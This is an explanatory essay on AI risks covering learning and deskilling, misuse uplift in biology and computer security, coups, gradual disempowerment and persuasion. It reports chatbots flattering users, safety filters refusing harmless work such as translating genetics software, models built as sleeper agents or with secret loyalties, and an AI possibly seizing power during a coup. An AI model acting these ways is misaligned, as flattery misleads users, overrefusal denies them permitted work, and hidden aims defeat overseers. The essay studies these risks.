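Whether the results are good or bad seems to depend on whether the student still does the work. Chung and colleagues' analysis suggests that the better sequence of problems helped by keeping students engaged. In the quantitative part of *StudentBench*, people who did more correct practice learned more. Students can skip the practice with an ordinary chatbot, but less easily with a tutor that withholds the answer.

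This is still only a likely explanation. The Turkish tutor withheld answers, but it also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, so we can't tell which change prevented the harm. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such studies, describes one trial with the opposite result. Unrestricted AI tutoring raised exam scores by 0.34 standard deviations, so some students evidently learn a lot from a chatbot that would give them the answer. Restricted access raised scores by 0.13, which could be due to chance. Students in that trial were rewarded for doing well on the exam, but the Turkish pupils also had an incentive because their scores counted towards their grades, so incentives alone don't explain the difference between the two studies.

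Ming's forecasters strongly disliked an AI that made them think, so companies that sell chatbots probably also have a commercial reason not to offer one.

### An AI that agrees with you

Sycophancy is a model's habit of agreeing with its user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

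*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) describes three experiments on political views with more than 3,000 people in total. Talking to a chatbot that agreed with them made people's views more extreme and more certain. People tended to see a chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and one that disagreed with them as biased.

Both sets of experiments measured attitudes and intentions soon after a conversation, so we can't learn from them how long the effects last or how often people act on them. But they show a weakness in using AI as a second opinion. Someone with a sycophantic chatbot counts her own opinion twice, much as the radiologists counted the same shadow twice. If she has made a mistake, the AI won't catch it, and she will feel surer than if she had never asked. This can happen without deliberate manipulation, which is a separate danger.

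Developers can train models to disagree with users more often. But if users prefer the flattering version, a company that measures success by user ratings will be tempted to keep it.

### More papers on fewer topics

AI could also weaken a group's judgement while every member does better. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered about a 5 per cent narrower range of topics, and the scientists doing it engaged with one another's work 22 per cent less.

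Hao and colleagues attribute this to AI drawing scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data. Moving to those subjects makes sense for each scientist, since AI is more useful there, but it leaves fewer people working on questions where data is scarce.

The individual gains probably owe something to ambitious scientists adopting AI sooner. The records go back decades before ChatGPT, so much of the AI in these papers was specialised software for analysing data, and a chatbot that can discuss any subject might have a different effect. And 5 per cent is small enough that, if each scientist does produce far more, science as a whole could still learn more about most subjects, including many of the neglected ones.

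### Could a society stop noticing serious errors?

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) seems to link augmentation very strongly to lost skills. The study used a language model to write 8,356 short accounts of how AI agents might cause trouble in 2,078 work tasks. In 1,782 of these accounts, workers lost skills or stopped overseeing the AI properly, and 97 per cent of those involved augmentation rather than automation.

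These scenarios are imagined. The 45 workers who rated a sample found them plausible, but their ratings don't show how often such things happen. The 97 per cent figure also depends partly on the study's definition of automation as replacing the person completely, which leaves nobody at the task to lose the skill. In about 80 per cent of the scenarios on lost skills or oversight, the worker stopped questioning or checking the AI. The language model rated 79 per cent of these scenarios as having "limited" severity and almost none as critical.

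Weaker skills and judgement would lead to catastrophe only if a serious error spread widely, got past nearly everyone who might have caught it, and did irreversible damage before its consequences revealed it. Suppose ten people independently check a flawed plan, and each has a 50 per cent chance of spotting the flaw. The chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000. If relying on AI cuts each person's chance of spotting it to 20 per cent, the chance that all ten miss it rises to about 1 in 9. With fifty such people, the chance that they all miss it falls to about 1 in 70,000.

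A society can tolerate a lot of deskilling if enough people check things independently. But if fifty people ask the same AI whether a plan is sound and all accept its answer, the plan has really been checked only once. The main danger is that everyone comes to depend on the same judgement, which could happen even if most of them could still spot a flaw in the plan by looking for themselves. Asking a different AI would help, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes.

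Deskilling also becomes harder to reverse as time passes. The Norwegian trial suggests that experienced doctors can go back to working without AI, but people who never learned a skill need someone to teach them. If careers last 40 years and a profession stops training beginners properly today, half its members will lack the skill in 20 years, and nobody will be left to teach it in 40. La Malfa and colleagues cite a 1983 warning by Bainbridge that the more reliable a system is, the less people practise the skills they would need if it failed.

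*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI use show how people use the skills they already have much better than they show whether people are forming new ones. For example, employers can see what a young programmer produces with AI, but not what she would understand without it. The paper's concern is that we might not be able to tell if AI were eroding learning on a large scale, though it does not claim that this is already happening.

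Testing people without AI is one solution. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete unsupervised, and compared their records with those of entrants to two international contests that ban AI and supervise people in person. The results suggest that qualifying for these contests selects people who used AI alongside practice rather than in place of it.

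Such tests are difficult to run outside a contest hall. The developers METR studied often refused to work without AI, and in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

Reliance on AI could therefore lead to catastrophe, but only if several things go wrong together, and no study has shown this happening. It is most plausible where few people can check the work and mistakes take a long time to show. Supervising advanced AI may be one such job. Shen and Tamkin point out that as AI systems become more capable, people who understand less of the code will find the systems harder to supervise.

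### Writing and calculators

Optimists can reply that people have worried about this since Socrates complained about writing. Few people regret being slow at long division, because they nearly always have a calculator. Losing one skill can also leave more time for a better one. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accounting software, which let accountants spend less time on sums and more on improving their clients' bookkeeping and tax planning.

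This is a good reply when the tool is reliable and nearly always available, and people have some other way to catch mistakes. If you multiply 1,237 by 456 on a calculator, you can check that the answer is near 1,200 times 450, or 540,000. As AI improves, more of its uses will meet these conditions. The chatbot that got half the Turkish pupils' problems wrong used a 2023 model, and current models are far better at school maths. Someone who only needs the answer now has much less reason to learn the method than in 2023.

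The comparison with calculators is weaker for work in which AI still makes mistakes that its users can't predict. When a calculator gives a wrong answer, the user has nearly always pressed the wrong key. A calculator also leaves the user to decide what to calculate and what to do about the result, whereas a chatbot can make those decisions too. A chatbot may also change its answer to suit what the user hopes to hear, which a calculator doesn't do.

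Writing is a poor comparison for a different reason. A person who writes something down still has to work out what to write. The Turkish pupils who asked for the answer skipped the thinking they were at school to learn to do.

Autopilot may be a better comparison than either. It is very reliable, but pilots must be able to fly without it when it fails. Bastani and colleagues note that America's aviation regulator responded to overreliance by recommending that pilots use autopilot less, to keep their skills. Hospitals could do the same by having doctors work without AI on some days. The Polish clinics already did this, but their doctors may have got worse anyway, so a hospital would also need to measure how well its doctors do on those days.

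## How far do AI tools help people who want to cause mass harm?

The argument about misuse concerns people who use AI to do harm on purpose. It applies even if AI never acts on its own, because a chatbot that only answers questions would still be dangerous if it made mass killing possible for people who couldn't manage it before.

### How many people could do it, and how many would try?

The argument comes down to a multiplication:

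expected attempts per year = number of people able to cause mass harm × yearly chance that any one of them tries

Suppose 1,000 people have the ability to cause mass harm, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any given year. On average, there would be one attempt every 1,000 years. If AI gave a million people the same ability, there would be about one attempt a year, even if each person were no more likely to try.

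Most attempts would probably fail, or the police would stop them. The last column below assumes that one in 100 succeeds:

| People able | Yearly chance that each tries | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | One in 1,000 years | One in 100,000 years |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | One a year | One in 100 years |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | One in 100 years | One in 10,000 years |

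At one success in 100 years, the chance of at least one within 50 years is about 39 per cent.

All of these inputs are guesses. The yearly chance of trying is probably the hardest to estimate, because hardly anyone has ever had the ability. The people who have it now mostly spent years in training, and they have colleagues and careers to lose. People who got the ability from a chatbot wouldn't have gone through that training or built those careers, so they might be more likely to try. But they would also have to persist through months of tedious work, and few people who want to kill millions are patient enough to do that.

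Others made versions of this argument before chatbots existed. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) models how long a civilisation lasts once thousands or millions of people can end it. The model has one number for how lethal the civilisation's biotechnology is and another for its psychology and society. Sotos used data from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to inform the first number. Even with optimistic values for the second, he calculated that humanity's median survival time is decades to centuries.

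Sotos also calculated that only one civilisation in 10²⁴ would be left after 80 times the median survival time, and suggested that this could be why nobody has met any aliens. Halving 80 times gives that figure, so his model effectively keeps the yearly risk constant. But a civilisation that survived one attack would presumably tighten its laws and build better defences.

In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) suggested more generally that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation almost certain by default. By devastation he meant something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. One of his examples is home biology tools that would let anybody with basic training kill millions.

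The words "by default" matter, because Bostrom thought the world could escape by greatly strengthening preventive policing and global governance. That would mean a lot of surveillance, which is dangerous in other ways. To find out whether AI tools are such a technology, researchers have to measure uplift, which is how much access to AI increases someone's ability to complete a harmful task.

### What beginners managed in a laboratory

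The best evidence in biology comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. Participants worked alone on five tasks, from measuring small amounts of liquid to producing a harmless virus. Together, the tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

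Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6 per cent).

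Other results suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though the difference on each could be due to chance. In the task of growing human cells, 69 per cent of them succeeded, against 55 per cent of those without AI, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Because so few people had finished the core tasks, the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

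Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique from a video than from a written description. People with AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Beginners may also have been unable to tell when the AI was wrong, much like the worse users in the experiments on decisions.

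The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17.5 per cent.

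We can still put these numbers into the formula by assuming that AI increases the number of able people by the same factor as it increased success on a typical task. With a factor of 1.4, one attempt every 1,000 years becomes one about every 700 years. With 2.62, the top of the range, it becomes one about every 380 years. Both increases are far smaller than the thousandfold increase in the example.

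This estimate is very rough and could be too high or too low. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and didn't ask anyone to combine the steps into one project, so a real attempt would be much harder. But small gains at several steps can multiply into a large one. And if almost nobody could carry out an attack without AI, we can't reliably use a ratio measured on easier tasks to estimate how many could with it.

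Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. The AI in the trial is now well over a year old, and newer systems make fewer mistakes in biology. People are getting better at using AI, and it may increasingly come with tools that do some of the laboratory work. The trial also tested only beginners, and AI may be more useful to someone who can spot its mistakes. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". These users were not beginners, though the report doesn't show that they intended to make a weapon.

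### Where the developers draw the line

Anthropic uses two thresholds to judge how dangerous its models are in biology and chemistry. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon.

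Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having passed CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, explains that it is hard to be sure whether a model passes CB-1, so the company assumes that it does and adds protections. This precaution doesn't contradict the laboratory trial, because it doesn't mean that anyone has seen an undergraduate succeed.

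Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 because it had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had similar weaknesses. In an Anthropic trial, biologists with PhDs used that earlier model to write laboratory plans. Their plans were better on average than those written with an older model or only the internet, but every one contained errors that would have made it fail. Anthropic also noted that even a perfect plan would leave a lot of difficult laboratory work.

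These judgements rest on the opinions of a few people, who don't always agree. Two of the chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 thought it about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero out of four.

Anthropic has also changed its CB-2 threshold. The April 2026 version covered any model that could significantly help a team make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that, read literally, this already included many models, because they make people more productive in general. The new wording is clearer and closer to what the company had been testing for, but outsiders have some reason to be uneasy when a company rewrites a limit that its own products are approaching.

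In November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't passed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. No team working with a Claude model had produced a plan that graders scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way round the models' remaining weaknesses, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". The weak-link formula gives a reason to share his doubt. If poor judgement holds a model back, improving everything else will barely change the results, and testers will see slow progress. Once the judgement improves too, all the earlier improvements will show up in the results at once.

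### Claude Mythos Preview and computer security

AI has changed computer security faster than it has changed biology. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations the model and up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could repair their software first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes this approach as differential access, because defenders get the tool before attackers do, but the approach also limits a powerful tool to very few organisations.

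Sceptics suspected that Mythos's cyber capabilities were exaggerated, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored about as well on some tests and had been released without disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached a different conclusion about each of two skills.

One skill is exploiting a known flaw, for example to take over a computer. Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of tests, most of which measure this skill, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (with a range of three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some of the confusion about how the two models compare arose because people had tested GPT-5.5 against an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners.

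The improvement is less certain for the other skill, finding flaws in the first place. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing also greatly increased spending on the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a widely used piece of software that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Elsewhere, the model's main advantage seems to be that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. That saves people a lot of checking, which was a bottleneck for the programmers too.

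In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, British government testers at the AI Security Institute similarly called the model a step up from earlier ones, especially at simulated attacks with many stages. But they couldn't tell whether it would succeed against well-defended systems, the journalist Quinn reported.

Two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable, the public version, passes questions on some risky topics to a weaker model, which happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Mythos, which lacks some of these safeguards, went to a small group of defenders. Anthropic kept this arrangement for later versions, and invites organisations working on security or biomedical research to apply for access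 to Mythos in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

In software, defenders have some advantages. They can search their own code for flaws before releasing it, and once they fix one, they can send the fix to every customer at almost no cost, though customers still have to install it.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Its makers fix 50, and an attacker finds 10 at random. On average, five of the attacker's 10 will still work. Now suppose AI helps both sides, and the makers fix 95 while the attacker finds 40. On average, only two of the attacker's flaws will still work, even though the attacker found four times as many.

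But that assumes everyone installs the fixes straight away. If only half the customers have installed them when the attacker strikes, better AI for everyone nearly triples the average customer's exposure, from 7.5 flaws the attacker knows about to 21. Epoch AI similarly concluded that making abilities like Mythos's widely available would require much faster repairs to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

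This also suggests that AI help with finding flaws should be easier to get than help with exploiting them. Anthropic has moved in that direction. Since version 5.1, it has let the public Fable model look for flaws in source code, but it still blocks riskier uses.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks because people can't be protected with a software update. After a new disease appears, people have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine and persuade others to take it, and thousands may die in the meantime. AI can speed up the design work. In one exercise in the Mythos 5.1 system card, teams of biologists and AI experts had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of specialists, and seven of nine participants said they couldn't have done the task without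 the AI. But the slow parts of a defence, such as testing and manufacturing, come after the planning.

Biological attackers also face delays, so defenders could still have the advantage in biology for now. A computer criminal can test an attack thousands of times in an afternoon, but someone working with living material has to wait for it to grow and may not know why it died. AI that only gives advice therefore probably helps computer criminals more than it helps would-be biological attackers. That would change if machines did the laboratory work, because attackers would avoid many of these delays while defenders would still have to vaccinate people one by one.

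A single successful attack is most likely to cause mass death if it is biological, but AI's help to attackers is best documented in computer security. Most computer attacks lead to theft or disruption, and people can usually restore their systems afterwards, although an attack on hospitals or power stations could kill.

### Can anything stop a capable attacker?

The simplest reply to the misuse argument is that a lack of information was never the main obstacle. The laboratory trial supports this, because beginners with a great deal of information mostly failed. The reply is less convincing as a permanent defence, since practice, better instruction or automated equipment could overcome a beginner's clumsiness.

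AI companies can also make their models refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic uses automatic filters to block dangerous conversations as they happen and checks who gets unrestricted access. With these safeguards, it rates the risk from known weapons as low but not negligible. But the filters can't determine a user's intent, and much of the knowledge that would help an attacker also helps a vaccine researcher.

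As a result, the filters block a lot of innocent work, and most of the people they affect were never a threat. Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes asking Fable to help translate his own genetics software into another programming language. The filter rejected the request at once. In August, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 per cent, while still barring work in sensitive fields such as virology. Independent testers now monitor such changes. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) regularly tests models from ten developers on 542 questions, to see whether they refuse the hazardous ones and answer the harmless ones. In early November, the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 per cent to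 57 per cent.

Safeguards also fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one case in which the company's logging was off too. A company's filters also don't cover models that people can download and run on their own computers. Epoch AI cites a start-up's claim that even small downloadable models can recognise several of the security flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Restricting a tool therefore mainly delays misuse, which is worthwhile if defenders use the time.

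At a later stage, companies that make DNA to order can screen both the order and the customer, whichever AI the customer used. This targets a physical step that a chatbot can't do for anyone. But it needs nearly every seller to take part, and AI might help a customer disguise an order. Mythos 5.1 couldn't do this reliably when Anthropic tested it, although the company doubts that the test is a good guide to real attacks.

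Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks rather than trying to keep tools away from attackers. In biology, that could include cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine. These measures would also protect people from natural diseases, and they would keep working even if a dangerous model leaked. But they take years to build, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have been reluctant to pay for them.

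None of these defences has to be perfect if they work independently. Suppose one person tries each year. If safeguards stop nine attempts in ten, screening stops nine in ten of the rest, and nine in ten of those that remain fail in the laboratory, one attempt in 1,000 will succeed, or about one success every 1,000 years. This calculation is too optimistic if the same people tend to get past every defence. A skilled biologist needs less help from a chatbot, knows more about ordering materials and makes fewer mistakes at the bench. If one attempt in 100 came from a skilled biologist, and half of those succeeded, there would be a success about every 170 years.

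## Who gains power when AI amplifies people unequally?

The attackers in the last section start out with little power. AI tools could also be dangerous in the hands of people who already have a lot of it, such as presidents, generals and the heads of AI companies. The tools can be dangerous in this way even if they help everyone, because power depends on how people compare with one another. Imagine that 1,000 people want to rule a million others, and that everyone is equally capable. The million have 1,000 times the combined capability of the 1,000. Now suppose a tool doubles what each of the million can do, but lets each of the 1,000 do 2,000 times as much. The two groups are now equally powerful, even though the tool has made everyone more capable.

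Real power doesn't add up this neatly, and it is far less concentrated today. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for people choosing careers, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1 per cent. Researchers have described two ways AI could change this. A small group could seize power because it no longer needs other people's help, or institutions could gradually stop serving people's interests because they no longer need people's work.

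### Seizing power without help

Even a dictator can't run a country alone. He needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse an order, work slowly or warn someone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this restraint:

1. AI becomes better than the top human experts at skills that help people seize power, such as designing weapons, planning and hacking.
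2. A head of state, a military official or the head of an AI company gains control of these systems, perhaps because hardly anyone else can use the best ones.
3. That person uses AI to replace the people who might have refused to help.
4. They seize power, and strikes and civil disobedience fail because AI does the strikers' work.

The AI's loyalty could be open or secret. A president might insist that military AI put his orders above the law. Or the head of an AI company might have AI systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later generations, including those an army uses. Researchers have made "sleeper agents", models that hide an aim until they can act on it, but hiding one through several generations and an army's testing would be much harder.

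Replacing people with AI also makes a plot easier to hide. If each member has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, a plot with 100 members has about a 0.6 per cent chance of staying secret (0.95¹⁰⁰), while one with five members has a 77 per cent chance. Real plotters choose people they trust, so large plots sometimes work. They also don't need the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough when the plotters persuaded other forces not to intervene.

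Most of this argument depends on agents rather than tools. A chatbot that only gives advice could help a coup plotter plan strategy, write propaganda or find gaps in the constitution, but he would still need soldiers. Advice may be more useful to an elected leader who wants to stay in power by weakening courts and elections. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research suggesting that democracies now decline this way more often than through classic coups.

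One reason for doubt is that mature democracies almost never have coups, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. That record is reassuring about the near future, but it comes from a world in which every coup needed a lot of people. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) objects that AI will eventually make authoritarian governments less secure, because their AI agents may break the law or turn against them, and the workers AI replaces will be angry. The risk of disloyal AI might well make a ruler hesitate, but angry workers are less of a threat to a ruler who doesn't need their work and has machines to police them.

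Readers of *AI-enabled coups* also worried that precautions could backfire. A leader might use the threat of a coup as an excuse to put allies in charge of AI companies. Another reader argued that a coup could be the lesser evil if the chance of AI seizing power for itself was above 10 per cent. This assumes that an AI takeover would be ten times as bad as a coup, and that a human ruler would end the race that makes such a takeover likely. Someone in the same discussion replied that a plotter would have to trust the AI with almost everything, because most people would oppose him and he couldn't ask many of them to watch it. So an attempted coup would also give a disloyal AI a good opportunity to seize power.

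### Institutions that no longer need people

Nobody has to plot anything in the process described by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without people.
2. Firms and governments replace people with AI because it is faster or cheaper, and those that hold back lose out to their rivals.
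3. As these systems come to need people less, they have less reason to serve them.
4. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers, for example, can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.
5. People end up unable to command resources or change anything important, and may even struggle to survive.

A government that depends on taxing its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and to listen to them. Governments that get most of their money from oil need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a government that gets most of its money from AI companies. A government that has replaced its soldiers and officials with AI also has fewer people who can refuse its orders.

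The obvious remedy is to tax the AI companies and give everyone an income. This would keep people fed, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them.

Officials who use AI to augment their thinking can start to lose power to it. A politician might ask AI which law to pass, then how to write it, and then what the existing law means. She still makes every decision, but the AI has chosen her options. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes officials in this position as still signing off on policies while machines determine which ones are possible.

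Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track how much influence people are losing. One possible measure is labour's share of national income, which in America has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. The record low that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in 2026 isn't comparable because it covers only businesses, but a long fall in either measure would match what the theory predicts.

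Davidson, who also co-wrote the coup report, gives the main objection in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. When wages disappear, income will go to the people who own the machines. Even if AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it. People with money could also pay for films, news and companions that were good for them, which would limit the harm from AI-made culture. He can't see how the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies would all lose control if honest AI advisers were warning them. He therefore expects gradual disempowerment would either leave a small elite in charge or depend on AI that doesn't do what people want. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

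This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it shouldn't reassure people outside the elite much, because Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence this way. Ownership may also protect people less than he expects, because it depends on a government willing to enforce it. For example, officials collect British taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. But British kings lost their power partly through civil war and revolution, which does little to support the idea that people give up power without noticing.

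Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts describe how each change makes the next one worse but leave out the people who organise against it, even though societies have often changed the course of a technology. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that pressure from competitors is hard to withstand, and that a government with advanced AI might predict and shut down protests before they had any effect. If both are right, resistance works best early, while institutions still need the people who are resisting. Davidson thinks a gradual problem can wait until we understand it better, but the advantage of resisting early is a reason not to wait too long.

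*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds a test for both theories. Concentrated power isn't a catastrophe in itself, so anyone who predicts it will cause one should explain how the powerful would do harm and why courts, elections and rivals would fail to stop them.

### AI that changes people's minds

Public support makes it easier to take or keep power. An AI that argues for a cause amplifies whoever chose the cause, and the person it is talking to may gain nothing.

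*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), reports the largest experiments, which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. In the most persuasive set-up, a conversation moved people's agreement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who had started out opposed. Among some participants surveyed again a month after an earlier round of conversations, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

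Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the right instructions up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. The most effective methods made the model include more factual claims, and more of those claims were false. With this training, a small model that anyone can download did about as well as a leading commercial one, so persuasive AI wouldn't be limited to governments and large companies.

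Narayanan and Kapoor predict something narrower, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at getting others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions rather than actions, and agreeing with a policy isn't necessarily against anyone's interests.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, by Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), comes closer to testing the prediction. About 1,200 people took part in an online quiz in which right answers earned money. Either another person or a Claude model tried to talk each quiz taker into a particular answer. The model succeeded more often than people did, even when arguing for a wrong answer that would cost the quiz taker money. Choosing a wrong answer counts as acting against one's own interests, but only slightly, since little was at stake. The human persuaders earned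 money for succeeding but weren't trained professionals. Neither experiment tests the exact prediction, though the quiz is some evidence against it.

AI could also change politics without being more persuasive than a trained person, because it can talk to many people at once. Ten-minute conversations with 10 million voters would take about 1.7 million hours, or a month's full-time work for 10,000 canvassers. A campaign would have to recruit them all, and some would quit if they found out they were spreading lies. With AI, a handful of people could run the whole campaign. Voters would have to agree to the conversations, though, and the other side could use AI too.

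The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks everyone will have an AI assistant at least as clever as the one trying to persuade them, which will block manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to set out this reasoning from a podcast interview. Such an assistant would help a lot against strangers, but less if the persuader controls it. In a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, people ask their AI advisers about a merger between two AI companies. The advisers, made by those companies, say the merger is in the national interest.

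### Military use in 2026

Soldiers sometimes refuse orders they think are illegal or wrong. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI that controls weapons could allow such refusals. It also describes why commanders might replace people anyway. If a rival's machines are faster and cheaper, keeping human operators looks irresponsible.

A company that refuses to let its AI do certain things provides a similar check. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the American government for assurances that it wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), an appeals court upheld the designation in September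 by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A California court had already ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

Both sides have a point if the coup report is right. A company that can stop a government from using AI for mass surveillance is a useful check on that government. But a company with that much influence over an army's AI might also be able to build a secret loyalty into it.

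The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 raises the separate problem of whether people can stay in charge at high speed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every minute and a half, although many people can review targets at once. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

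Nobody has publicly established what part AI played in that strike. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon hadn't released its findings, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wanted limits on how the military used the model. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role Claude had played, if any.

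### Would wide access keep the few in check?

Optimists answer that giving everyone else the same tools is the best protection against a powerful few, much as Benson-Tilsen argued for raising everyone's intelligence. LeCun expects new AI methods to spread through the industry so quickly that nobody keeps a decisive lead. 80,000 Hours, which worries a lot about concentrated power, accepts that this could happen. Companies may keep competing to sell their best models, and AI might help citizens see what their governments are doing or take part in decisions more directly.

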